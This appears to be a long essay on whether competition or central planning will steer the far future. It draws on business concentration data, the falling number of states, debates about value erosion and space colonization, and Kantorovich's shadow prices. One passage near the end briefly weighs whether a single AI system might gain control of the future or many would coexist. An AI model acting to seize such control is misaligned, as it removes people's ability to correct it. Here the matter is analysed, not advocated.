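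The United States had 5.8 million corporations in 2010, so the top 1 percent, with its 97 percent share, was about 58,000 separate firms rather than one central planner. In 1930 it was fewer than 5,000. The growing number of corporations could raise the top 1 percent's share even if no firm grew, because each time many tiny companies register, the top 1 percent includes more firms. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by following fixed numbers of firms and by comparing the top 1 percent with the top 10 percent. Concentration rose on these measures too. In manufacturing, the 100 largest firms' share of assets rose from around 20 percent in 1909 to more than 50 percent in the 1970s.

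Other rich countries show a similar pattern in sales, but not in jobs. For *Business Concentration around the World* (2026), Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann collected similar records from market economies in Asia, Europe, North America and Oceania. In the countries with sales data, the top 1 percent of firms typically made about 50 percent of sales in the 1950s and about 80 percent by the 2010s. But the largest 1 percent by number of employees had roughly half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century. Employment did become more concentrated in retail and wholesale trade, and countries differ somewhat. According to NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), the top firms' share of jobs in France fell from near 65 percent around 1970 to about 55 percent in 2020, while in Switzerland it rose from near 40 percent in the 1930s to about 47 percent.

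This matters for Simon's picture because he counted people. If the Martian came back today and did the same, the biggest green areas would contain about the same share of the workforce as they did a few generations ago, but those people would handle more capital and output. Ma and colleagues suggest that as machines became cheaper, large firms, which can more easily afford to automate, expanded by buying machines instead of hiring. Sales figures probably exaggerate the change a little, since a supermarket chain's sales include the value of food that other firms grew and packed.

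Trade statistics have the opposite fault of understating planning. When a carmaker sends engines from its factory in one country to its assembly plant in another, customs officers record an export, even though a manager ordered the shipment and nobody bargained over it. Growth in world trade can therefore come from planned transfers within firms as much as from market trade between them.

The economist Ronald Coase compared firms in a market to "lumps of butter coagulating in a pail of buttermilk". In a 2024 draft, Ma and colleagues write that the lumps have been expanding. They say technology may have made it easier to bring together knowledge scattered among many people, a problem Hayek thought central planners could not solve, but they also mention that winner-take-all effects may have become stronger. Gwern puts more weight on computing. Technology companies routinely solve logistics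 problems with millions of variables, and Gwern sees little sign that they are turning to markets for their internal decisions. Even so, Gwern thinks every corporation eventually grows to its level of incompetence, always at a size much smaller than the whole economy.

### States, and the forecasts of a single one

States have grown over a much longer period than firms. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes 12,000 years in which many bands, tribes and chiefdoms gave way to far fewer states and empires. Large polities rose and fell repeatedly, and one only occasionally grew much larger than any before it.

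*Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution* offers a simple model of the overall growth in the size of political units. Some number N of villages fuse into a chiefdom, N chiefdoms fuse into a simple state, and N simple states fuse into a complex state, so the sizes are in the ratio 1 : N : N² : N³. If N is ten, it takes only six rounds of fusion to turn a million villages into one state.

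Several scholars have extrapolated the trend to its apparent end. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, in *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, called it "irresistible". Turchin (2005), in a research proposal, described expanding state formation as a long-term trend that "will probably eventually result" in a single world state. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, also give dates for their projections.

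Their method starts from the fact that a plain count of states is misleading, since it gives Monaco the same weight as China. They use the "effective number", which political scientists developed for counting parties:

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of the world's land or people that belongs to state i, and the sum runs over all states. Ten states of equal size give an effective number of 10. If one state has 91 percent and nine others have 1 percent each, the effective number is only 1.2. Taagepera and Nemčok find that this number has fallen exponentially over 5,000 years, by about the same proportion in each equal stretch of time. If the trend continued, the number would reach one, meaning a single world state, around the year 3700 measured by area and around the year 5000 measured by population.

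The gap of 1,300 years between two measures of the same thing is good evidence that the dates are very unreliable. Such extrapolations are very sensitive to the slope. Suppose the effective number were 16 today, so that four halvings would bring it down to one. A single state would arrive in 1,600 years if each halving took 400 years, and in 2,800 if each took 700. Anyone fitting a curve to ancient empires with uncertain borders and populations could easily be wrong by that much.

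The curve also can't be used to predict the next century. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because the European empires and later the Soviet Union broke up. A reversal of that length barely changes a trend measured over 5,000 years, so another reversal just as long would also be compatible with the trend.

The end of the curve has a more basic problem. The world in the example above still contains ten independent states, even though its effective number is only 1.2. If some of the nine small states had nuclear weapons, the largest would have rivals it could not safely ignore. The fusion model has a similar gap at the top. It assumes that conflict and subordination work in essentially the same way at every level. Villages or kingdoms can join together against a common enemy, but a union of the last few blocs would have no enemy outside it. One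 bloc might still conquer the rest, but past mergers under outside pressure are weak evidence of how likely that is.

Several international organizations that might seem like the beginnings of something larger have recently lost members or powers. The World Trade Organization's appeals court became unable to hear new cases in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. The United Kingdom left the European Union in January 2020. In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization, which ran the campaign against smallpox. These organizations may recover later, but their losses show that states and firms can become more powerful while the institutions above them weaken.

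### Why people steer small things better than large ones

People run families, companies and public health campaigns with some success, but hardly anyone in 1870 was hoping for a world with nuclear weapons and a warming climate. To steer the world's long-run course, people would have to foresee where their actions lead, care about the distant result, and act together. A company has these abilities to some degree, because its managers can forecast next year's sales, mostly agree on wanting a profit, and can give orders. A national government does less well because its forecasts have to cover more and its citizens disagree about more, and humanity as a whole does badly at all three.

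People already have some foresight about the coming decades, some concern for later generations and some ability to make treaties, and all of these could improve. If they improved enough, people might begin to decide in advance which new technologies, institutions and ideologies gain a large influence on the world. That change might be permanent, because people with that much foresight could also anticipate threats to their control.

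Many parties with different aims could bring about such a change without a single ruler, if they were good at foreseeing dangers and agreeing on how to avoid them. They could leave most decisions to individuals and still prevent developments that almost nobody wanted.

The size of organizations is therefore a poor measure of how much of the world is planned. Fifty medium-sized states with reliable treaties might together have more control over the world's direction than two enormous states that distrust each other. Yet by effective number, spending or corporate concentration, the world with two states would look much closer to central planning.

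### Could AGI make organizations much larger?

Gwern's claim that companies outgrow their competence depends on employees having aims of their own. Coase had asked why firms exist if markets are so good at allocating resources. His explanation, as Gwern presents it, is that dealing with outsiders is expensive, because people have to negotiate, protect trade secrets and guard against betrayal. Putting everyone under one authority avoids some of these costs but creates others. Managers have to supervise employees to keep them working toward the company's aims, and a large company needs further managers to supervise the managers. At some size these costs exceed the benefit of growing.

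AGI could remove much of that cost. Copies of a single system might all share one aim, or all faithfully serve one owner, and would then have no reason to bargain with or hide information from each other. Their owner could run a far larger organization than any existing firm, perhaps a whole national economy, before it became unwieldy. If such an economy were also richer and stronger in war, competition would push other countries to adopt central planning too.

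This kind of pressure has arisen before. When the Soviet Union looked as if it might outperform the market economies, many people in the West supported a move towards central planning. Their theory was plausible but turned out to be wrong, which is a reason not to rely on the argument.

It is also unclear what would force the slower countries to follow. A firm that is much less efficient than its rivals goes bankrupt, but a country with an inefficient economy usually survives, though poorer than it could have been. Its voters may remove the government, but then governments are competing to please voters, which isn't the same as competing to produce the most. A defender of the argument can answer that a country that keeps falling behind loses resources and bargaining power even if nobody invades it, and eventually has little say in anything important. That seems right over centuries, but over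 a few decades the pressure would come mainly from the threat of war.

Even if the whole argument is correct, it implies very large organizations rather than a single one. Several countries or companies might have AGI at about the same time, and each could grow until it met the others. Copies in different organizations would share no aim. The argument also covers only the problems caused by conflicting aims. A planner with perfectly loyal subordinates would still have to find out what people need and what things cost.

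### Rivalry among larger planners

Bigger organizations don't necessarily compete less. Kwon and colleagues point out that concentration can rise in the whole economy while it falls in the market for a particular product or in a particular place. When a national chain opens a branch in a town with only one shop, retail becomes more concentrated nationally, but the town's residents have two shops to choose from instead of one.

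Better planning can intensify rivalry between states. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments each planned their own nuclear forces in great detail, but neither planned the combined total, which resulted from each side trying to match or outdo the other. Two badly organized states could not have built so many warheads. In Assadi's terms, this was an evolutionary process, although very capable planners carried out every step.

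Having fewer units may weaken selection, however. Suppose 100 firms differ in some practice that affects their growth. They merge at random into 20 groups of five, and each group adopts the average practice of its members. The variance between units then drops to about a fifth of its earlier value. If the practice still affects growth as it did before, the Price equation implies that selection among the groups changes the average practice only about a fifth as fast. The merged groups would have more freedom to pursue aims other than growth, because their closest rivals would be more like them.

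Hanson expects governance that becomes more competent, and not just larger, to have the opposite effect. A capable government can take its society far in any direction it chooses, including directions that leave the society less able to last or spread. Societies would then differ more than they do now. Hanson thinks this variation would be "highly adaptive" in the long run, meaning that selection would have more differences to act on, though he warns of a painful transition. On his view, the spread of competent planning could bring a period of especially strong selection among planners.

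Which effect is stronger probably depends on how organizations grow. Mergers that blend the habits of their members reduce the differences between units, while rulers with strong convictions and effective ministries increase them. No one chooses the direction of the whole world in either case. If rivalry among the units weakens, the world may drift, because each planner has more freedom within its own unit but still has no authority over the others.

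The growth of organizations shows that planners can manage far more than Adam Smith believed. Smith thought large companies would be impossible to govern, because managers who handled other people's money would always be careless and wasteful. The 1,000 largest American companies now take in about half of all US company revenue, as Ma and colleagues note. But these companies grew while competing with rivals, and companies that were governed as badly as Smith predicted have mostly gone bankrupt or sold themselves. We see the survivors, so their success is weak evidence about how well a planner would do if no competitor could ever replace it.

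## Must competition wear away what people value?

Competition may weed out badly run companies, but the usual reason for wanting to end it is that it rewards whatever helps competitors win, which need not be anything people care about. So far, what wins and what people value have overlapped enough to give rich countries cheap food, recorded music and paid holidays. Several writers think this overlap could be temporary.

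### Minds that drop what they don't need

Bostrom questions whether we should trust evolution to keep improving things. Life on Earth has gone from microbes to thinking beings. But if life had died out on 99.9 percent of planets before producing anyone able to reflect on its history, the observers on the remaining planets would still all see progress in their past. And even if past progress was inevitable, the conditions that produced it could change.

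Bostrom's scenarios involve uploads, which are computer emulations of particular human brains. Suppose engineers learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of others. An upload could then buy time on a specialist arithmetic module to do its accounts, hire another module to put its thoughts into words, and let a third manage its life. Modules built to a common standard would work together more easily, earn more and spread. Uploads that did everything themselves would earn less and slowly lose ground.

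Each purchase makes sense, but the eventual result might be a busy economy of modules with no whole minds left and nobody conscious. Bostrom compares the modules to corporations and states, which are complicated but presumably feel nothing themselves. He allows that human-like bundles of abilities might be the most efficient, for example if a mathematics module worked only with a language module tailored to it. But human minds evolved under the limits of neurons, which nobody can copy or rewire at will, and a different design might be more efficient once those limits are gone.

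In another scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. The fittest worker of the future might have no use for jokes, dancing or friendship.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a way of showing off, even though animals and people put a lot of effort into display. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads could reproduce by copying themselves. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also prove its abilities with less effort, much as lenders now look at bank statements instead of expensive suits. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

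Beings who still valued play might die out, or they might keep what they had while their share of the world shrank towards nothing. Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because others would take almost all the resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Secure property rights would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Why present wealth may mislead

These scenarios seem remote partly because most people in rich countries live far above subsistence. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson argues that this is a brief exception. Average income has been rising because output has grown faster than population. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, but our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so income growth has to stop.

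Population growth might not stop even though people in rich countries now have few children, because some groups within those countries have many. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious community whose women have had nine children on average. If one person in 10,000 belongs to a group that grows 1 percent a year faster than everyone else, the group will make up half the population after about 925 years. This assumes that the children keep their parents' way of life, and many might not. Over a million years, though, even a tiny advantage in growth rate would be enough for a group to become the majority. Hanson concludes that incomes will fall to near subsistence unless "strong central controls" prevent it.

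With uploads, this could happen very quickly. Bostrom suggests that their population could double in days. Even if people colonized space in every direction at the speed of light, they would gain new resources at a rate that grows only with the square of time, while an unrestricted population grows exponentially.

The arithmetic about income is hard to dispute, but the return to subsistence also requires reproduction to stay unrestricted nearly everywhere. One reader of Hanson's post replied that whoever is in charge will restrict it once it causes problems. Another reader of Overcoming Bias argued that countries with small, rich populations would have a surplus to fight with and would defeat the crowded ones. If so, competition between countries might keep people above subsistence. But these countries would have to spend much of the surplus on fighting, which would leave their citizens less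 to use as they liked.

Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime" because people are rich enough to hold beliefs and values that don't help them survive and still live long, happy lives. Assadi adds that technology now changes too fast for selection to sort good practices from bad. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and this probably weakens their economies somewhat. If technology stopped changing, such handicaps would have much longer to take effect.

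### Giving things up to keep pace

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2014) describes a more general pattern, which he names after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who give it up pull ahead, and the others have to copy them or lose. Once everyone has done it, nobody has an advantage any more and the valued thing is gone.

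In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts fourteen such situations in the essay. In one of them, fishermen fail to use filters that would benefit them all, because they can't punish anyone who goes without. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and each month a filter costs its owner $30 and prevents $1 of damage to every fisherman. When all the filters are running, any one fisherman can gain $29 a month by switching his off. If they all do this, each saves $30 but suffers $100 of damage, leaving him $70 a month worse off.

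Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have held this process back, and that technology will weaken all three. This is most convincing for physical limits. An employer can't make people work 24 hours a day because they have to sleep, but software can run without rest. It is less convincing for coordination, since better monitoring could also make agreements easier to enforce.

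Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, calls the long-run danger of competition value erosion. AI developers in a close race have a reason to cut corners on safety. Dafoe points out that the same reasoning applies to anything else people value that makes them less competitive, and suggests that global competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes how the pressure can spread, as it did with farming, because other groups must adopt an advantageous practice or lose their resources.

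The pressure to sacrifice a value depends on how much the sacrifice improves the chance of winning. A firm far ahead of its rivals can be generous and still win, while one in a close race may not. Competition also doesn't erode values that help a competitor win. An airline whose planes keep crashing will lose its passengers, so competition protects the kind of safety that passengers notice. Dafoe's present-day examples all have other causes too, such as tax policy in the case of equality. They make erosion plausible, but they don't show whether it would stop somewhere or continue until nothing was left.

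### A race across space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models an extreme case mathematically. Colonists land at a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" that found new colonies further out. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonists differ in what they want, each colony can act as it likes, and enough time has passed for selection to determine who is at the front.

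If a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, the colony founds on average

G = N/A

new colonies in the next generation. Let x be the distance between one colony and the next, and T the time from one landing to the next. The speed of the front is then the largest value of x/T for which G is at least 1.

To see why, suppose colonists stay at each star for 50 years and launch 1,000 seeds. If one seed in 500 survives, each colony founds two more, so G = 2. A more impatient group stays only 40 years and launches 500 seeds. Each of its colonies founds only one more, but that is enough to continue the line, and the group crosses the same distance in less time. Eventually it is the only group at the front, until a still more impatient group overtakes it. At the very edge, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another.

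Colonists who stop to build concert halls fall behind the front. Those who fall behind by accident still have their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

Hanson's model of space colonization leaves large amounts of matter untouched wherever using it would take too long. He suggests that a wave of fast colonists could have passed our part of the galaxy and left it looking as empty as it does. Slower colonists with other aims could follow and use what was left. A second wave at 79 percent of the speed of the first would reach about half as much space, since volume grows with the cube of distance. Hanson says that neglecting slower waves may be the paper's most serious gap. So even without coordination, the model doesn't imply that the fastest colonists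 consume everything.

It is also a conditional forecast. Hanson (2008) writes that the colonists' character depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom considers whether people who foresaw one of these outcomes could stop the more ruthless competitors from ever appearing. Exact copying wouldn't be enough. Some people alive today would happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure, and minds also change as they learn, grow and combine with others. To prevent all such changes, a society might have to ban experiments and stop developing, which Bostrom thinks would be bad in itself.

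He prefers to change the incentives. A government could tax minds that outsource their functions and subsidize those that remain whole. Outsourcing would continue where it was most productive, while beings who enjoyed life could still prosper.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who care about such beings could pay for them without a government's help. More productive competitors might rob these people, openly or by influencing the law. Their values, or their children's, might change, with more people leaving the way of life than joining it. And even if a million people wanted such beings to exist in the far future, each would know that one contribution made almost no difference, so they might all spend their money on something else.

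A single country couldn't use taxes to solve the problem, because they would slow its growth and neighbours without them would pull ahead. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. A government that foresaw this might drop the policy before any neighbour overtook it. Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because only a singleton would have no outside competitors.

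Bostrom also describes another way a singleton could form. In a general war over resources, pleasure-loving and ruthless minds might fight side by side in shifting alliances. If minds could commit themselves permanently, some of the pleasure-loving ones could join the winning side and be safe for good. The winning alliance would be a singleton, but Bostrom would rather create one without the war.

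All this assumes that protecting what people value slows growth for as long as the protection lasts. If people could put off the slowdown until growth no longer mattered, a country wouldn't need to control its neighbours.

### Compete now, spend later

Shulman and Christiano base their reply on this possibility. Someone who wants the stars for happy lives has as much reason to get there quickly as someone who wants them for anything else. Both can use the fastest strategy until there is nothing left to claim, and they need to behave differently only after that. Christiano calls the general form of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses it in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*

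Two colonizers start out equal in size. One grows continuously at 3 percent a year, while the other uses a little of its resources for music and grows at 2.9 percent. After t years, the first is e^(0.001t) times the size of the second. If the second then gives up music and also grows at 3 percent, that ratio stays the same.

| Years of slower growth | Ratio of faster to slower | Slower colonizer's share |
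|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 0.005% |

A small disadvantage is therefore survivable unless it lasts too long. No one could grow at 3 percent a year for 10,000 years, since that would multiply their resources by about 10¹³⁰. Because competition through growth must eventually end, small differences have less time to compound, which helps the patient colonizer.

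In space, having a purpose could be a much smaller disadvantage. A self-copying probe would have to carry a great deal of information about navigation and engineering. Instructions to create happy lives at the end might add a billionth to that and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and chance collisions with dust would make more difference. Because our universe is expanding, all but the nearest few billion light-years are out of reach, so the faster probes could not get far enough ahead to surround the slower ones, as they eventually would in an endless universe. These figures are guesses, but they could be wrong by a factor of a million without changing the result much.

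Patient colonizers would also have less reason to waste resources on speed as fewer stars remained to be claimed. Early in the race, using up one star might win many others, but once all the stars are taken, speed gains nothing. Hanson accepts that patient colonists could end up with a large share of the unburned resources if they held a large share of the frontier at the start, though he warns that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. It may be easier to design probes with that self-control than to find it in people.

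The reply's main weakness is that it depends on the race ending. If the owners of a galaxy must keep arming against their neighbours forever, they may never have time for music. Bostrom also mentions the possibility that some pleasure-lovers survive only by permanently suppressing their tastes. Waiting is also a loss for everyone who lives during the race, because they live as competitors.

### Rivals who want the race itself

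Carlsmith thinks the reply removes some common fears. One is that humans won't be able to compete with AGI as workers. Carlsmith agrees that they won't, but workers don't have to share the aims they serve. A family can hire a guard who cares nothing for its children, and AI systems could likewise compete on behalf of people who could not compete themselves.

Carlsmith also separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay treats as one. The first is the fishermen's problem. They would all prefer to have the filters, so an enforceable agreement would help every one of them. The same is true of many arms races, and he is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier. The second problem is that some competitors might want exactly what the others hope to avoid. He calls these competitors locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

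A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips wouldn't do this, because it needs the galaxy to make paperclips. No one can bargain with locusts to stop, because they want to burn galaxies.

This advantage has limits. Early on, when speed could win many galaxies, patient colonizers would burn some galaxies too. They would refuse only where burning a galaxy was likely to gain them less than one galaxy. They would lose some territory as a result, but keep more usable resources than if they had copied the locusts. The locusts' advantage would be most dangerous if it also helped them in war, because then they could come back and take what the others had saved.

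Carlsmith lists other ways copying a rival might fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may involve great suffering. People who want to protect fragile human bodies have a weak point that others lack, and those who don't care what their descendants value don't need to use resources to keep values stable. Some ideas may be more persuasive than others, and agents who don't stop to reflect may act sooner, even if this is a mistake by their own standards.

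Carlsmith admits that this exercise is somewhat unfair, because he can choose the most awkward opponent from all possible value systems. Bad agents might have scruples and weak points of their own. Nobody has seen a true locust, and perhaps none would ever arise. But competition might produce one gradually, by favouring agents who valued growth for its own sake slightly more than their rivals did.

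He concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop locust-like agents from gaining power. This might mean banning the creation of such agents, or limiting space colonization and military growth. He finds the idea frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A body powerful enough to enforce these limits could also become a global tyranny.

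### Would a competitive world be so bad?

Hanson is much less troubled by competition. In *This is the Dream Time* he says our distant descendants will be "basically happy" even near subsistence. Our forager ancestors also lived near subsistence for ages, and their behaviour mostly suited their world. He expects our descendants to be similarly well adapted and to have fewer harmful delusions than we do.

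The post asserts this happiness without arguing for it. People can be poor and happy, but we evolved to feel pain and fear as well as joy. Assadi suggests that digital workers might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. If both kinds worked equally well, competition would not favour the happier kind.

Carlsmith thinks that even a world of locusts might contain some value. To spread between the stars, locusts would have to be very intelligent, and they would probably go on learning. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious. Such a world might also be more varied than one covered in paperclips, since competitors would keep finding new strategies. He is more doubtful about pleasure and beauty, and points out that agents who cooperate for their own benefit have no reason to be kind to the weak. He suggests that we might feel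 about such a world as we now feel about wild nature, which people judge in very different ways.

One member of Carlsmith's audience objected that competition often rewards goodness, because firms in a market succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever has money. If unconscious machines owned most of the wealth, factories would compete to serve the machines. The market would work as well as ever, but it would help people only to the extent that they still had money to spend.

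Some of this disagreement is about values, and no discovery would settle it. If Hanson is right that lives in his future would be happy, someone who cares only about happiness could welcome that future, while someone who thinks leisure and art matter in themselves could still consider it a great loss. Bostrom and Hanson also mean different things when they praise or fear what is adaptive. Bostrom remarks that a plague that killed every mammal would prove its fitness, but that would not make its victory good.

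### Facts that could decide the question

Other parts of the disagreement are factual, such as how many times colonists would have to stop and start again. In Hanson's model, they move in short hops, so selection has many generations in which to act. *Space races* describes an alternative in which colonists travel much further at a time, so there are few generations and internal competition might lead to different strategies. *Relativistic Colonization* reports the most extreme version, in which a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. The original planners could then give every probe its instructions, and selection would have little to act on until the probes arrived.

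Another question is whether a colony could hold its territory with few resources. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated a chance of about 80 percent that defence beats attack in space, and concluded that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. This assumes that locusts would take nearly everything if attack were easier and very little if it were not. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare, which nobody has experienced.

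Strong defences also wouldn't protect against everything. The same commenter mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a change in the state of empty space would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. If a small group could set it off, every colony's survival would depend on the restraint of all the others.

Nobody knows whether consciousness makes a mind more efficient. If it does, or if every sufficiently capable mind is conscious, competition would not produce Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules. His other scenario, in which conscious workers never rest, would still be possible.

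The outcome also depends on whether one AI system gains control or many of similar strength coexist. A single system's aims would determine the future, so a mistake in them could be permanent. With many systems, people could learn from the first mistakes, and a well-behaved majority could contain a dangerous minority much as police contain criminals, provided attack was not much easier than defence. But if weaker systems kept forming alliances against whichever one was ahead, none could win outright, and competition might continue for a very long time. Small competitive disadvantages would then have time to compound, and patient agents might never be able to safely use their resources for what they value.

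## Could a central planner do the work that competition does?

Anyone who wants to end competition has to find another way to allocate resources and weed out practices that fail. Under competition, steel and labour tend to go to the firms that expect to earn the most from them, and the firms, farms or peoples that keep to failing practices lose ground to others. Economists have argued for more than a century about whether a planner could allocate resources, but far fewer people have asked how a planner would notice that a whole society had adopted a harmful practice.

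### Can planners do without markets?

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Mises imagined a state that owns every factory, mine and farm. Its citizens receive coupons for consumer goods and can swap those goods, so a cigar comes to have a price in cigarettes. But nobody buys or sells mines or machines, so these have no price.

Planners may know that they would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 800, but they would find it much harder to decide whether to dam a river for electricity or extend a coal mine. The two projects use different amounts of labour, steel and land over many years, and without prices the planners can't add these up. A private company can add up their costs in money, and if it makes a loss, it learns that others have better uses for the same materials. Mises thought that without this check, all long chains of production "would be gropings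 in the dark".

Publicly owned firms already existed in 1920, and they could make economic calculations. Mises argued that this was because they bought and sold in the markets around them and copied improvements from private rivals. A national planner can similarly look up the world price of copper, but a planner for the whole world would have no outside market prices to consult.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange agreed with Mises that planners need prices, but thought they could find the right ones by trial and error. In his scheme, which Jacek Kochanowicz describes in an introduction to Mises's essay, a Central Planning Board announces a price for every input. Managers of state firms choose the cheapest methods at those prices and expand production until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. If wool runs short, the Board raises its price, and if wool piles up in warehouses,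 the Board lowers it. Lange expected investment to be steadier than under capitalism and incomes to be more equal, because nobody would live off capital.

A private owner who overlooks a cheaper method loses money, but Hayek doubted that a state manager would bother to look for one. The Board could check only by redoing the manager's calculations, including those for methods the manager never tried.

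In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) raised the deeper problem that nobody has all the facts a planner would need. A shipper knows which steamer is leaving half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts soon go out of date, and they disappear from statistics, which lump together goods that differ in place and quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

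That person still has to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices could provide that knowledge. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and tens of thousands of people start using less tin, though hardly any of them know why.

Lange's Board also announces prices, so the tin example doesn't refute him. But traders can adjust prices faster and in more detail. The Board might change the price of steel once a month, while a trader can offer a discount this afternoon on one damaged load in one port.

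### A plan that produces its own prices

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found another way to get prices for inputs. His method, linear programming, calculates the most valuable combination of products that a given stock of inputs can yield, along with a price for each input.

Suppose a planner has some wool and labour to make coats and blankets, and has decided that a coat is worth 70 points and a blanket 40.

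| | One coat | One blanket | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wool (kg) | 2 | 4 | 160 |
| Labour (hours) | 6 | 2 | 240 |
| Value (points) | 70 | 40 | – |

If the planner makes c coats and b blankets, the problem is to

maximize 70c + 40b, with 2c + 4b ≤ 160 and 6c + 2b ≤ 240.

If the planner makes only coats, the labour runs out after 40 coats, worth 2,800 points. If the planner makes only blankets, the wool runs out after 40 blankets, worth 1,600 points. The best plan uses up both inputs, so the two limits become equations, and solving them gives 32 coats and 24 blankets, worth 3,200 points.

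Now suppose another 10 kg of wool arrives. The best plan becomes 31 coats and 27 blankets, worth 3,250 points, so the extra wool is worth 5 points per kilogram. Ten extra hours of labour would instead allow 34 coats and 23 blankets, worth 3,300 points, so an hour is worth 10. Economists call these values shadow prices. They also follow from the condition that the inputs for each product in the plan cost exactly as much as the product is worth. With w for a kilogram of wool and h for an hour of labour,

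2w + 6h = 70 and 4w + 2h = 40, so w = 5 and h = 10.

The planner can now answer the kind of question that Mises thought unanswerable. Suppose an engineer invents a way to make a coat from 3 kg of wool in 5 hours. This costs 65 points at the shadow prices, and the coat is worth 70, so the planner should adopt the method. A method that takes 1 kg of wool and 7 hours would cost 75, so the planner should reject it.

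Mises was therefore wrong to think that input prices can come only from exchange. But this planner had only two products and knew the stocks, the methods and the value of everything in advance.

### How the calculation grows

The statistician Cosma Shalizi has worked out what it would take to plan a whole economy this way. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, takes as his starting point *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planners. Suppose there are n quantities to choose, m limits on them, and an allowed error of ε. For the best methods Shalizi knew, the guaranteed number of steps is proportional to

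(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε).

If the number of limits grows in proportion to the number of products, n, the work grows roughly as n^3.5. A problem 1,000 times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million different products in 1983, counting each type of ball bearing separately. Shalizi generously assumes a computer that solves a problem of that size in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in two places as two products. With 1,000 places, the computer would need about 1,000 years to compute a single plan.

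Those speeds are from 2012, and a thousandfold improvement would cut the time to about a year. But 1,000 places is a low figure, and many goods also have to arrive at a particular time. If places and dates together multiply the number of products by a million, the work grows by a factor of 10²¹.

Accepting a rougher plan doesn't reduce the work much, because the work grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Tolerating errors of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves it. As far as Shalizi knows, computing just the best prices and leaving the rest to firms is as hard as computing the whole plan. A planner could also split the economy into parts and solve each one separately, but the parts are linked because nearly all of them need labour and electricity. If the planner ignores these links, each part acts much like a firm, and something like a market has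 to coordinate them.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott has argued that a modern computer could plan an economy. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replies that Cockshott solves an easier problem. Once someone has decided to make 32 coats and 24 blankets, and has chosen one way to make each, a computer can quickly add up the wool and labour required. The hard part is choosing those quantities and methods from all the alternatives.

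Fixed costs make planning harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much half empty as full, and once a plan includes many such costs, no general method can find the best plan quickly. But markets also handle fixed costs badly, often by producing monopolies, so a flawed plan should be compared with markets as they actually work. Shalizi credits the economist Joseph Stiglitz with the point that if real markets worked as well as those in textbooks, Kantorovich's planning would have worked too.

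Limited computing power is the obstacle to central planning that is most likely to shrink. One benchmark production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, because both algorithms and computers had improved. A detailed plan for the whole world is still far off, but planners can already calculate a great deal.

### Choosing what the plan is for

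The planner in the example simply decided that a blanket was worth 40 points. If the planner had chosen 60, the best plan would still have been 32 coats and 24 blankets, but wool would have been worth 11 points instead of 5, and an hour of labour 8 instead of 10. The engineer's new method would then have used 73 points' worth of wool and labour per coat, and the planner should have rejected it. The best way to make coats can therefore depend on how much the planner values blankets.

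A firm can avoid this problem by aiming for profit. As Shalizi points out, a whole economy can't, because its profits would be claims on itself. Kantorovich's solution was to fix the proportions of goods, such as three nappies for every towel, and then produce as many sets as possible, but someone still has to choose those proportions.

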